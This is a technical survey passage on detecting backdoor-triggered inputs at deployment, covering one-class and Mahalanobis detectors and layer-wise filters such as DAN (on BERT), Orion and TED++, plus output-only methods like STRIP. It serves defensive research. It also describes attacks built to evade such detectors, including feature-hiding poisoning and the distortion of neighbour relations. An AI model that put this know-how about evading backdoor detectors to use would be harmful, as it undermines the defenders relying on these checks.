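Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, draw a boundary around the clean data without estimating their density. A function Φ maps each vector into a new space, usually with many more dimensions. In that space, the method looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the clean examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible:

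minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every clean example i.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset, while ξᵢ is how far example i falls on the wrong side. The defender chooses ν, between 0 and 1. A small ν heavily penalizes leaving clean examples outside the boundary.

The solution depends on Φ only through the kernel K(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y), so nobody has to compute Φ itself. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The score is

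s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

The score is positive outside the boundary and negative inside. The weights αᵢ sum to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Only examples with a weight above zero, called support vectors, affect the score.

Every clean example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights sum to 1 and none exceeds this maximum, at most νn examples can be outside and at least νn must be support vectors. With 100 examples and ν = 0.05, at most five are outside the boundary and at least five are support vectors. These bounds apply to the examples used for fitting. New clean inputs may fall outside more often, so setting a threshold requires separate clean examples.

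The kernel width c matters as much as ν. Suppose the only clean examples are at 0 and 2, and ν is below 1. Each example gets a weight of ½, and the boundary passes through both. The point halfway between them scores 0.51 − 0.37 = 0.14 with c = 1, which puts it outside the boundary, and 0.68 − 0.78 = −0.10 with c = 4, which puts it inside. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit because clean examples support it from one side only.

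*Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) replaces the flat boundary with a small sphere that holds nearly all the clean examples. With a Gaussian kernel and matching penalties, the two methods give the same boundary, because Φ then places every point at the same distance from the origin.

### A hundred measurements from a hundred examples

The Mahalanobis distance needs the most data of the four. With 100 measurements per example, the covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. A hundred clean examples supply 10,000 numbers, about two for each entry.

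Worse, once the defender subtracts the mean, 100 examples span at most 99 directions. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least one direction, so C has no inverse and the score is undefined. A few more examples make C invertible but leave some estimated variances far too small. The table shows the estimated variances to expect from 100 independent, normally distributed measurements whose true variances are all 1. The ranges come from a law that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967.

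| Clean examples | Estimated variances, smallest to largest | Average squared score of the fitted examples | Average squared score of new clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.002 to 3.8 | 99 | 1,375 |
| 200 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 100 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 100 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 100 | 101 |

When the mean and covariance are estimated from 110 examples, new clean inputs have an average squared score about 14 times that of the examples used for fitting. With the true mean and covariance, both averages would be 100. The score divides by the estimated variances, so it gives most weight to the directions where the estimated variance is furthest below the true variance. Setting the threshold on separate clean examples would correct the false-alarm rate, but the weights would still be mostly noise, and the filter would catch fewer poisoned inputs than it would with the true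 mean and covariance.

Shrinkage moves the estimate towards something simpler. A common form replaces C with

(1 − γ)C + γvI,

where v is the average variance of the measurements, I is the identity matrix and γ is between 0 and 1. Each estimated variance λ becomes (1 − γ)λ + γv. With 100 examples and γ = 0.2, a range of 0 to 4 becomes 0.2 to 3.4, so the inverse exists and no direction has an enormous weight.

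Shrinkage also inflates variances that are truly small. In the two-measurement example, where the true variances were 1.9 and 0.1, B scored more than twice as high as A without shrinkage. With γ = 0.2, the scores are 2.67 for B and 2.16 for A. With γ = 0.5, they are 1.91 and 2.35, so A again looks more anomalous, as it did by Euclidean distance. At γ = 1, the ranking always matches the Euclidean one. Ledoit and Wolf published a formula in 2004 that estimates the γ with the lowest expected error in the covariance, but that γ may not be the best one for detecting triggers. Yi and colleagues instead add a small constant to every variance. This lets them use 512 features even when they have fewer clean examples than features, but the score then depends on the units.

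The principal-component residual avoids dividing by tiny variances, but the estimated directions may be wrong. Suppose one direction has a true variance of 5 and the other 99 have a variance of 1. With 100 examples, the first estimated direction will typically be about 30 degrees away from the true one. If the larger variance were below 2, the estimated direction would be almost unrelated to the true one.

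### Distances in many dimensions

The local outlier factor and the Gaussian kernel use only distances, so neither has a covariance to estimate. But distances become more alike as measurements are added. For two clean inputs with 100 independent measurements of variance 1, the distance averages 14.1 with a standard deviation of about 1. A trigger that shifts one measurement by five standard deviations would be obvious in that measurement alone, but it raises the typical distance to a clean example only to 15.0, an increase of less than one standard deviation. Even when the covariance is known exactly, the same shift raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance only from 100 to 125, and the standard deviation is 14.

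Real measurements usually depend on one another, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones. Breunig and colleagues applied their score to 64-number colour summaries of television images and found sensible outliers, with scores as high as 7. Still, *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists high-dimensional data as a common difficulty for classical detectors, including all four described here or their close relatives.

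A defender with few clean examples therefore does better with a handful of well-chosen measurements. Fu and colleagues' 2023 filter uses five kinds of measurement. A covariance matrix for five measurements has only 15 distinct entries, which 30 clean examples can estimate roughly.

### One detector per class or one for all

When the model is a classifier, clean inputs from different classes may form separate clusters. Suppose a single measurement is centred at −5 for one class and at +5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Across both classes, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 5.1. An input at 0 resembles neither class, but a Mahalanobis detector fitted to both together gives it a score of 0, the lowest possible. A detector fitted to either class alone gives it a score of 5.

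Fitting a separate detector to each class also lets the filter use the model's predicted label. If the model assigns an input at +5 to the class centred at −5, the combined detector gives it an unremarkable score of 0.98, but the detector for the predicted class gives it a score of 10. A backdoor may produce this mismatch when the trigger changes the label but leaves many measurements typical of the true class. A local outlier factor fitted to all classes together would flag the input at 0 but miss the mismatch, because it does not use the label.

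Splitting the clean set by class leaves each detector with less data. If 1,000 clean examples with 100 measurements each are split equally among ten classes, each class has 100 examples, too few for its covariance matrix to have an inverse. Fu and colleagues' 25,000 clean ImageNet images come to only 25 per class. One compromise is to subtract each class's mean from its examples and estimate a single covariance matrix from all the differences. An input's score is then its distance from the mean of its predicted class. In the ten-class example, the shared matrix is estimated from all 1,000 examples, but the method assumes that every class's examples are spread around their mean in the same way.

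### Neural detectors and recent comparisons

Neural one-class detectors also learn how to transform the input before scoring it. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network φ to map clean examples close to a fixed point a, and scores an input by ‖φ(x) − a‖. Even a small network with 100 inputs, 64 hidden units and 32 outputs has 8,448 weights, so it can map 100 training examples close to a without learning anything that would map new clean inputs there too. A network that maps every input to a would fit the training data perfectly but detect nothing. Li and colleagues note that Deep SVDD depends on restrictive design rules, such as omitting bias terms, to prevent this.

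Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, compared 18 detectors on the 47 datasets of ADBench, a standard collection of tables from areas such as finance, health care and network security. They fitted each detector once to normal examples only and once to data that contained the dataset's usual share of anomalies. Average AUROCs for five of the detectors were:

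| Detector | Fitted to normal examples only | Fitted to data with anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Principal components | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.747 | 0.709 |

When detectors were fitted only to normal examples, simple distance to the nearest neighbours beat every other baseline. The paper's own best method, which fine-tunes a large pretrained network, reached only 0.859. The local outlier factor's performance dropped the most when the fitting data contained anomalies, so a defender who doubts that the clean set is free of triggers has reason to avoid it.

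The comparison did not include the Mahalanobis distance. Yi and colleagues applied it to features from an untrained, randomly initialised network, and it averaged 0.864 on the same datasets. Their tests split the data differently from the comparison, and the one-class support vector machine averaged 0.796 in them and Deep SVDD 0.748.

The ranking of the leading methods is less stable. Li and colleagues ranked their neural detector first among 45 in 2025, but it averaged 0.847 in Yi and colleagues' tests and 0.808 in Bershtman and Cohen's, behind simpler nearest-neighbour methods in both. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (2026) reports 0.871 for a detector fitted with a direct formula instead of training, and takes its baseline figures from Li and colleagues' benchmark. These results fit the view in *ICLAD* (2026)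 that neural detectors do not consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data. These rankings were not designed to test trigger detection, so they are only a rough guide for a backdoor filter.

The choice of features can matter as much as the scoring formula. On photographs of manufactured objects with defects, Yi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.873 for Mahalanobis scores on features from an untrained network, and 0.906 for an earlier system that uses Mahalanobis scores on features from a pretrained network. Nearest-neighbour scores reached 0.947 with one pretrained network and 0.972 with a newer one. The systems also differ in other details, so the gaps are not due to the features alone.

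## Filters that read the model's hidden features

A stop sign with a yellow square on it differs from an ordinary stop sign by only a few pixels, yet a backdoored network gives the two different labels. The network computes its label through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. At some layer, the square must begin to outweigh the rest of the sign, and a defender who can read the hidden features can look for evidence of this.

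### How an ordinary picture becomes an unusual one

In 2020, Fu and colleagues treated the network as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of hidden features, followed by a decision function, which turns those features into a label. They supposed that in a backdoored network the extractor has learned features that respond to the trigger, and the decision function has learned to give the attacker's label when those features are active. This would explain how a filter could catch a trigger as ordinary as sunglasses, since a face-recognition network without a backdoor would probably not respond strongly to them.

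In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) similarly hypothesize that a trigger shifts the hidden features in a structured and repeatable way. They reverse the shift to repair the model's answer instead of rejecting the input. Backdoors in language models also seem to work through identifiable features, although *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds that these features differ between types of attack.

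Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide some of the clearest evidence on where the change happens in *Orion*. They attached small classifiers to image networks at several depths and trained them only on clean images. The classifiers' accuracy on clean images rose steadily with depth. On poisoned images, the shallow classifiers rarely gave the attacker's label, while the deep ones usually did. Heat maps were consistent with this, showing that the shallow layers used both the object and the trigger and the deepest layers used only the trigger.

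A poisoned stop sign has features like those of a stop sign in the network's early layers and like those of a speed-limit sign in its late layers. In between, its features may resemble those of no class, which a novelty detector can pick up. But they may also change from ordinary stop-sign features to ordinary speed-limit features without being unusual at any layer, in which case the only abnormality is that one image has both.

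### One layer and two checks

The 2020 filter of Fu and colleagues reads the features once, at the point where the extractor hands them to the decision function. The feature vector h has between 160 and 1,024 entries, depending on the task. The first check reduces it to three measures of size:

‖h‖₁ = Σᵢ |hᵢ|, ‖h‖₂ = √(Σᵢ hᵢ²) and ‖h‖∞ = maxᵢ |hᵢ|.

The method fits a separate local outlier factor detector to the clean examples of each class, and labels an input novel only if every class's detector rejects it.

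Three numbers are much easier to model than 512, but they don't show which features are active. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have the same three norms (4, 3.16 and 3). If a trigger switches some features off and others on to the same extent, this check cannot detect it. The detectors also had little clean data in the face-recognition task, with only nine images per person, fewer than the ten neighbours that Breunig and colleagues recommend.

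The second check compares the original model's label with that of the classifier trained on clean features. This classifier is usually a small network with two hidden layers, and it cannot have learned the attacker's rule. The filter flags an input if the first check classifies it as novel or if the two labels differ.

Fu and colleagues tried this on eleven backdoored networks. Seven of them show the range of results:

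| Trigger and task | Missed by novelty check | Missed by second classifier | Missed by both | False alarms, both checks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern, digits | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Background pattern, digits | 34.4% | 17.5% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| White box, traffic signs | 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Moving square, traffic signs | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Photo filter, traffic signs | 98.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 4.4% |
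| Triangle and square, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| Red lipstick, faces | 94.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 11.3% |

Used alone, the novelty detector let through more than 94% of poisoned inputs in seven of the eleven networks. The second classifier caught nearly all the inputs that the filter stopped in those seven, so crediting the results to novelty detection would be misleading. However, the novelty detector's threshold was so lenient that it flagged at most 0.45% of clean inputs in any network.

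The second classifier failed on the triangle and square, as it had on the box and circle. Although it was trained without triggers, it usually agreed with the backdoored network, which almost always gave the attacker's label. So by this depth, the extractor had already turned the picture into features that a classifier trained on clean images assigns to the target class, and only the size of those features showed that the input was poisoned.

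The two checks together reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 9% in ten of the eleven networks. For a CIFAR-10 trigger that alters one pixel in each corner, the rate fell from 92% to 4%. On ImageNet, it fell from almost 100% to 12%. Clean accuracy dropped by one or two percentage points for most of the digit and traffic-sign networks, but by eight to ten for faces and about nine for ImageNet. Fu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the small number of clean images per class, which makes the new decision function less accurate than the old one. Its mistakes on clean images are likely to become false alarms.

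The exception was a network whose trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole traffic sign. Its attack success rate was 90.3% without the defence and still 69.6% with it. When Fu and colleagues added random noise to copies of the clean images and trained both checks on the enlarged set, the rate fell to 7.75%, with no change in clean accuracy. They do not explain why this worked. They also used a poisoned test set to find out that the first version had failed, and a real defender would not have one. Adding noise from the start would be a reasonable precaution, but for the box-and-circle trigger on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 80.0% and raised attack success slightly, from almost zero to 1.35%.

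Fu and colleagues compared their filter with a more conventional one, a Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018. The Mahalanobis detector did no better overall. It caught every poisoned input in three of the networks, but it missed 17.7% of the poisoned inputs with sunglasses and failed on all three traffic-sign networks.

### Distances at every layer

A filter that reads one layer can detect a trigger only if it shows up in that layer's features. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for text. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and gave it six kinds of backdoor in turn. At each layer they computed the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean. The table shows the AUROC for separating poisoned sentences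 from clean ones using this distance alone.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word as trigger | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence as trigger | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Embedding poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

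Each of the six attacks is easy to detect at some layer. The last layer, which many earlier detectors use, is close to useless against RIPPLES. Layer 9 would have worked well against all six, but the defender has no poisoned sentences and so can't know this in advance.

DAN, the detector that Chen and colleagues built on this finding, therefore uses all the layers. Let hᵢ be the features of an input at layer i, cᵢⱼ the mean clean features of class j at that layer, and Cᵢ a covariance matrix shared by all the classes. The distance at layer i is

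Mᵢ(x) = minⱼ (hᵢ − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Cᵢ⁻¹ (hᵢ − cᵢⱼ).

Distances at different layers are on different scales, so DAN subtracts the clean mean mᵢ for that layer and divides by the clean standard deviation dᵢ. The anomaly score is the largest result:

s(x) = maxᵢ (Mᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / dᵢ.

The defender uses 80% of the clean set to estimate the class means and covariances, and the other 20% to estimate mᵢ and dᵢ. The split is necessary because, as the previous section showed, a Mahalanobis detector gives lower scores to the examples it was fitted to than to new clean ones.

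Taking the maximum suits a trigger that shows up strongly in a few layers. A jump of ten standard deviations at one layer raises the maximum to about ten but raises the average over twelve layers by only 0.83. But the maximum also gives each clean input twelve chances to look unusual. If the layers were independent and their clean scores normally distributed, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require raising the cutoff from 1.64 standard deviations for a single layer to about 2.63. This increase matters little when poisoned inputs stand out as clearly as they do in the table.

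In a test with four of the attacks, the filter missed an average of 0.8% of poisoned sentences when it used the maximum and 8.3% when it used the mean. It missed 23% with layer 6 alone and 70% with layer 12 alone. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of clean validation sentences.

Across all six attacks and at the same setting, DAN missed 0.5% of poisoned sentences from film reviews, 3.1% of poisoned full-length reviews and 9.5% of poisoned Twitter posts in a test of offensive-language detection. The next-best filter, RAP, which adds a word to the text and measures how the model's confidence changes, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. DAN's false-alarm rates on new clean text were between 5.2% and 6.2%, slightly above the intended 5%. DAN also runs the model only once per input, because it makes no altered copies.

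These figures count only texts to which the model gives the label an attacker would want, such as "positive" or "non-offensive". Chen and colleagues assume that the user knows which label this is. The figures also exclude poisoned texts on which the trigger failed. Even so, DAN missed 30% of the poisoned Twitter posts from one of the embedding attacks, and it missed 45% of poisoned texts when the model was DeBERTa, a newer language model, and the trigger was a sentence.

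### Classifiers that disagree with the final answer

DAN compares the features at each layer with the nearest class, regardless of the label the model assigns, so it can miss features that don't match that label. The novelty check of Fu and colleagues has the same limitation. Their second classifier does use the model's label, but only at one layer.

Orion extends the idea of a second classifier to several depths. The defender attaches side classifiers at evenly spaced layers, trains them on clean data and leaves the original network unchanged. Each one has a single layer of weights after a step that shrinks the features, so its answer depends mostly on what the network has computed by that point. Let pᵢ be the list of class probabilities from side classifier i, and pₙ the network's final list. The score adds up three measurements:

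- the total difference between each pᵢ and pₙ, counted once;
- the total change in direction from each list to the next, as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, counted twice;
- the total confidence of the side classifiers whose label differs from the final one, counted six times.

Suppose there are two labels, stop and speed limit, and two side classifiers. For a poisoned stop sign, the three lists might be (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1), which score 9.0. For a speed-limit sign that the first classifier labels with low confidence, they might be (0.4, 0.6), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), which score 1.2. The third measurement accounts for most of the gap. Huang and colleagues included it because the early layers also misclassify hard clean images, but usually with low confidence.

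In tests of Orion, the clean set was 1% of the size of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10), and the threshold accepted 95% of these clean images. The most demanding attack trained the network to give poisoned images features similar to those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, Orion caught 98.6% of these poisoned images, while three earlier detectors that rely on the last hidden features caught between 0.2% and 6.2%. On German traffic signs, Orion caught 85.8%, while the others caught between 2.9% and 29.4%. The published precision figures imply that Orion's false-alarm rates were about 7% and 4%, respectively. Orion's lowest detection rate was 75.4%, on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image.

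The side classifiers can also suggest the correct class for a flagged input, which most filters cannot do. Orion takes a vote among the side classifiers that disagree with the final label. The vote recovered the true class for about 80% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images when the same trigger worked on every class, but for only about 20% when the trigger worked on a single class.

### Ranking the neighbours

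In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe TED, a detector that uses clean examples directly, without training anything at each layer. TED stores the hidden features of a few clean examples from each class. When an input arrives, TED notes the label the model gives it. At every layer, it ranks all the stored examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one with that label. This produces a sequence of ranks, one for each layer.

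An ordinary speed-limit sign should have other speed-limit signs among its nearest neighbours in most layers, so its ranks should stay low. A poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed limit should be closer to stop signs in the early layers, and its rank should fall only in the later ones. Ranks are comparable across layers regardless of how many features each layer has, so TED doesn't need the normalisation that DAN uses. TED fits a PCA-based outlier detector to the rank sequences of the clean examples and flags inputs with unusual sequences.

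Mo and colleagues tested TED against a trigger that varies from image to image and works on only one class. TED caught all the poisoned inputs on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and flagged between 4.6% and 5.5% of clean images. They also put triggers on images of the other classes, where the trigger has no effect. TED flagged at most 4% of these, while Beatrix, an earlier detector based on correlations between features, flagged 47% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. Beatrix was detecting the trigger even when it didn't change the label, whereas TED was detecting the change in label. *IDEA* (2026) builds this distinction into its tests of 13 filters for software agents that operate phone apps, by including triggers given to a clean model and triggers that have no effect on the backdoored model.

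A filter that uses ranks can also miss a poisoned input, because even an input far from all the clean examples has a nearest neighbour. If that neighbour is a speed-limit sign, the poisoned input gets a perfect rank of 1. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, found that this happened in the middle layers of a CIFAR-10 network.

TED++ adds a limit on distance. Suppose the defender has m clean examples of each class. At each layer, the method finds the βm examples (rounded up) nearest to the input within each class, and takes the greatest distance between any two of them. The radius τ is the largest of these distances across all classes. The main tests use m = 5 and β = 0.5, which gives three examples from each class. If the nearest example of the predicted class is further from the input than τ, the input gets the worst possible rank, which is the total number of clean examples. Otherwise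 it keeps its normal rank. Because τ is the maximum over all classes, one class with widely scattered examples makes the limit more lenient for every other class.

The final score is the principal-component reconstruction error from the previous section, squared and applied to the rank sequence.

Take a network with four layers and a clean set of 15 images, five each of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Suppose that clean sequences vary only in their first rank, because the first layer cannot yet tell the classes apart, and that the later ranks are always 1. The detector can then rebuild any first rank exactly but expects a 1 everywhere else. The model labels three new images as speed limits:

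| Input | Ranks under TED | Ranks under TED++ | Squared error, TED ranks | Squared error, TED++ ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign with trigger A | 9, 6, 2, 1 | 9, 6, 2, 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Stop sign with trigger B | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 15, 1 | 0 | 196 |

The stop sign with trigger A still has stop signs as neighbours in the early layers. Its second and third ranks are 5 and 1 higher than expected, so the error is 5² + 1² = 26. With trigger B, the image is closest to a speed-limit sign from the second layer onwards, so it has the same TED ranks as the real speed-limit sign. But at the third layer, even the closest speed-limit sign is further away than τ, so TED++ changes that rank to 15 and the error becomes 14² = 196.

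Trigger A's first rank of 9 adds nothing to the error, even though it may be higher than the first rank of any clean image. The point (10, 10) in the previous section scored 0 for the same reason.

### TED++ with five clean examples per class

Le and colleagues gave TED and TED++ five clean examples per class and tested them on nine attacks. They compared both with IBD-PSC, a 2024 filter that amplifies a network's activations and checks whether its prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC was 0.967 for TED++, 0.830 for TED and 0.888 for IBD-PSC. The table also includes the other two datasets and separate results for Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, two attacks designed to make the hidden features of poisoned inputs resemble those of clean ones.

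| Test | TED++ | TED | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean of nine attacks | 0.967 | 0.830 | 0.888 |
| Traffic signs, mean of nine attacks | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.837 |
| TinyImageNet, mean of four attacks | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10, Ada-Patch | 0.996 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10, Ada-Blend | 0.931 | 0.623 | 0.859 |
| Traffic signs, Ada-Patch | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.971 |
| Traffic signs, Ada-Blend | 0.969 | 0.740 | 0.864 |
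| TinyImageNet, Ada-Patch | 0.960 | 0.585 | 0.999 |

TED++ had the higher average AUROC, but IBD-PSC scored higher on five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and three of the four on TinyImageNet. IBD-PSC's average was lower mainly because it fails against triggers that work on only one class. Against the attack that Mo and colleagues designed, its AUROC was 0.485 on CIFAR-10 and 0.335 on TinyImageNet, while TED++ reached 0.998 and 0.792. A defender who does not know which kind of trigger to expect therefore has good reason to prefer TED++, although IBD-PSC was usually at least as good against the simpler attacks.

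The 0.792 is TED++'s lowest result in these comparisons, and it means that TED++ ranked about one clean-poisoned pair in five in the wrong order. On TinyImageNet, it also scored only 0.882 against the simple kind of patch Gu and colleagues used in 2017. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, its lowest scores were between 0.91 and 0.92, including against the trigger that slightly warps the whole image, which was also Orion's weakest case.

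Small differences between the scores mean little. Every CIFAR-10 AUROC for TED and TED++ is a multiple of 0.0004, which is what a test on 50 clean and 50 poisoned images would produce. With so few images, an AUROC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.03. TED's lead over TED++ against the warping trigger, 0.965 to 0.917, could easily be chance, but the gap between them on Ada-Blend, 0.931 to 0.623, is too large for that.

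### Do clean and poisoned features always separate?

Detectors that look for outliers in the last hidden layer assume that poisoned inputs lie apart from clean ones there. Results for RIPPLES, Orion's feature-hiding attack and the attack of Mo and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. Mo and colleagues argue for the weaker assumption that a poisoned input and a clean input with the same label change in different ways as they pass through the network. For example, a poisoned stop sign and a clean speed-limit sign must change differently because they start out different and end with the same label.

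A filter may still fail to detect this difference. The change might occur within a single layer, or the filter might summarise the layers in a way that hides it, as TED's ranks did for trigger B. Hard clean images can also resemble one class in early layers and another in later ones, so some overlap with poisoned inputs is likely.

Le and colleagues conclude that any poisoned input takes an inherently different path through the network. They note that poisoned and clean images were still separate in most layers under Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, which other researchers had built to show that separation can fail. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in text when they trained backdoors to keep poisoned features close to clean ones. The distances shrank overall, but poisoned texts were still distinguishable in some layers. The researchers suspect that hiding a trigger at every layer at once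 is difficult.

This evidence supports reading several layers instead of one, but it comes from a limited set of attacks, most of which were not designed to evade the detector that caught them. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), a follow-up to TED, an attacker can adapt by distorting the neighbour relations TED depends on. The AUROC of 0.792 on TinyImageNet also suggests that poisoned inputs do not always stand out.

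Even where poisoned and clean inputs have distinct features, an unusual input may not be poisoned. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rebuild each image's features as a weighted average of clean examples from the same class, then examine the remainder. They warn that a large remainder may only mean that the clean examples do not cover some normal variation. Their method therefore looks for many images whose remainders point in the same direction, as they would if a single trigger had shifted them all. With 30 clean examples per class, it caught over 99.5% of poisoned images on average, with false alarms below 2%. But it searches a training set, where all the poisoned images are present at once, whereas a filter at deployment receives inputs one at a time.

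## Filters that use only the model's outputs

When a model returns only a label, the defender cannot use any of the filters in the previous section, but can still submit altered copies of the input and see whether the label changes. A trigger strong enough to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign should also affect how such alterations change the label.

### Blending the input with other images

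*STRIP* applied this idea to images in 2019. It blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, so that each copy looks like a double exposure. The model then gives a probability for every class on every copy. If yₙⱼ is the probability of class j for copy n, the average entropy is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ yₙⱼ log₂ yₙⱼ.

Each blended copy of the input contributes 0 to the entropy H if the model is certain of its answer and 1 if it is split evenly between two classes. Blending two ordinary images usually leaves the model unsure. If a trigger survives the blending, the model stays certain of the attacker's label, so low entropy is suspicious and −H can serve as the anomaly score.

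This formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies receive the same label. If the model confidently gave ten blended copies of a clean digit ten different labels, H would be 0, just as it would for a perfect trigger. The formula also needs the model's probabilities, so STRIP cannot work with a service that returns only labels.

In STRIP's first tests, with a small trigger on CIFAR-10 and 100 blends per image, the 2,000 clean test images had an average entropy of about 0.97 and a minimum of 0.029. None of the 2,000 poisoned images exceeded 0.00000001, so any threshold between that value and the clean minimum would have made no errors. A trigger consisting of a cartoon cat spread faintly across the whole image was just as easy to detect. Handwritten digits were a little harder, because the model's predictions had fairly low entropy even for blended clean digits.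 With the false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP relies on the trigger having the same effect on any image and remaining intact after blending. *STRIP* excludes from its scope triggers that work only on certain classes. In a test where the trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, clean and poisoned images still had different entropy distributions, but the defender would have needed poisoned examples to use the difference.

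Fu and colleagues tested STRIP in 2023 on triggers that violate both conditions. One trigger raises a handwritten digit's label by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. Blending in another digit can therefore change the attacker's label, and STRIP's AUROC was 0.457. Other triggers alter the whole image, and blending can destroy their effect. STRIP's AUROC was 0.402 for a photo filter applied to traffic signs, 0.424 for slightly warped traffic signs, and 0.510 for slightly warped CIFAR-10 images.

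### Five measurements

The filter that Fu and colleagues built in 2023 cuts and pastes instead of blending, so whatever it moves from one image to another keeps its full strength. It needs only labels. Let z be the incoming image, x₁ to xₙ the clean images and f(·) the model's label. For a central region of a given size, the filter makes three sets of altered images:

- aᵢ is the clean image xᵢ with the centre of z pasted in.
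- bᵢ is the incoming image z with the centre of xᵢ pasted in.
- cᵢ is z with random noise added to every pixel.

The five measurements, including the robustness measure introduced earlier, are the shares of these images that keep a particular label:

robustness: r = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(aᵢ) = f(z)}

weakness: w = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(aᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}

sensitivity: s = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(bᵢ) = f(z)}

inverse sensitivity: s′ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(bᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}

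noise invariance: Inv = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(cᵢ) = f(z)}

The names can mislead. High sensitivity, for example, means that z keeps its label even after losing its centre.

Suppose z is a stop sign with a yellow square in the middle, which the model labels as a speed limit. The defender has four clean images, and the model gives these (invented) labels:

| Clean image xᵢ | Centre of z pasted into xᵢ | Centre of xᵢ pasted into z | z with noise |
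|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Speed limit | Stop | Speed limit |
| Speed limit | Speed limit | Stop | Speed limit |
| Warning | Speed limit | Warning | Speed limit |
| Warning | Speed limit | Stop | Speed limit |

All four images in the second column have z's label, so r = 1. Only the speed-limit sign keeps its own label, so w = 0.25. In the third column, the pasted centres cover the square and no image is labelled as a speed limit any more, so s = 0. Two of those labels match the clean image that supplied the centre, so s′ = 0.5. The noise changes nothing, so Inv = 1.

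The next table compares this input with an ordinary speed-limit sign and with a stop sign that has the square in a corner, again using invented labels.

| Input, labelled as a speed limit | r | w | s | s′ | Inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Stop sign, square in the centre | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Stop sign, square in a corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

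The trigger square can be detected from robustness when it is in the center of the image. When the square is in a corner, the region does not contain it, but the reverse paste then fails to remove it, so sensitivity is high.

Weakness is computed from the same pasted images as robustness, but it can detect a trigger when robustness looks ordinary. Suppose the region contains the trigger that raises a digit by one, and the filter pastes it into a 3, a 5, a 7 and a 9, which the model then labels 4, 6, 8 and 0. If z's own label is 4, then r is only 0.25, which may look ordinary. But w is 0, because the labels of all four clean images have changed.

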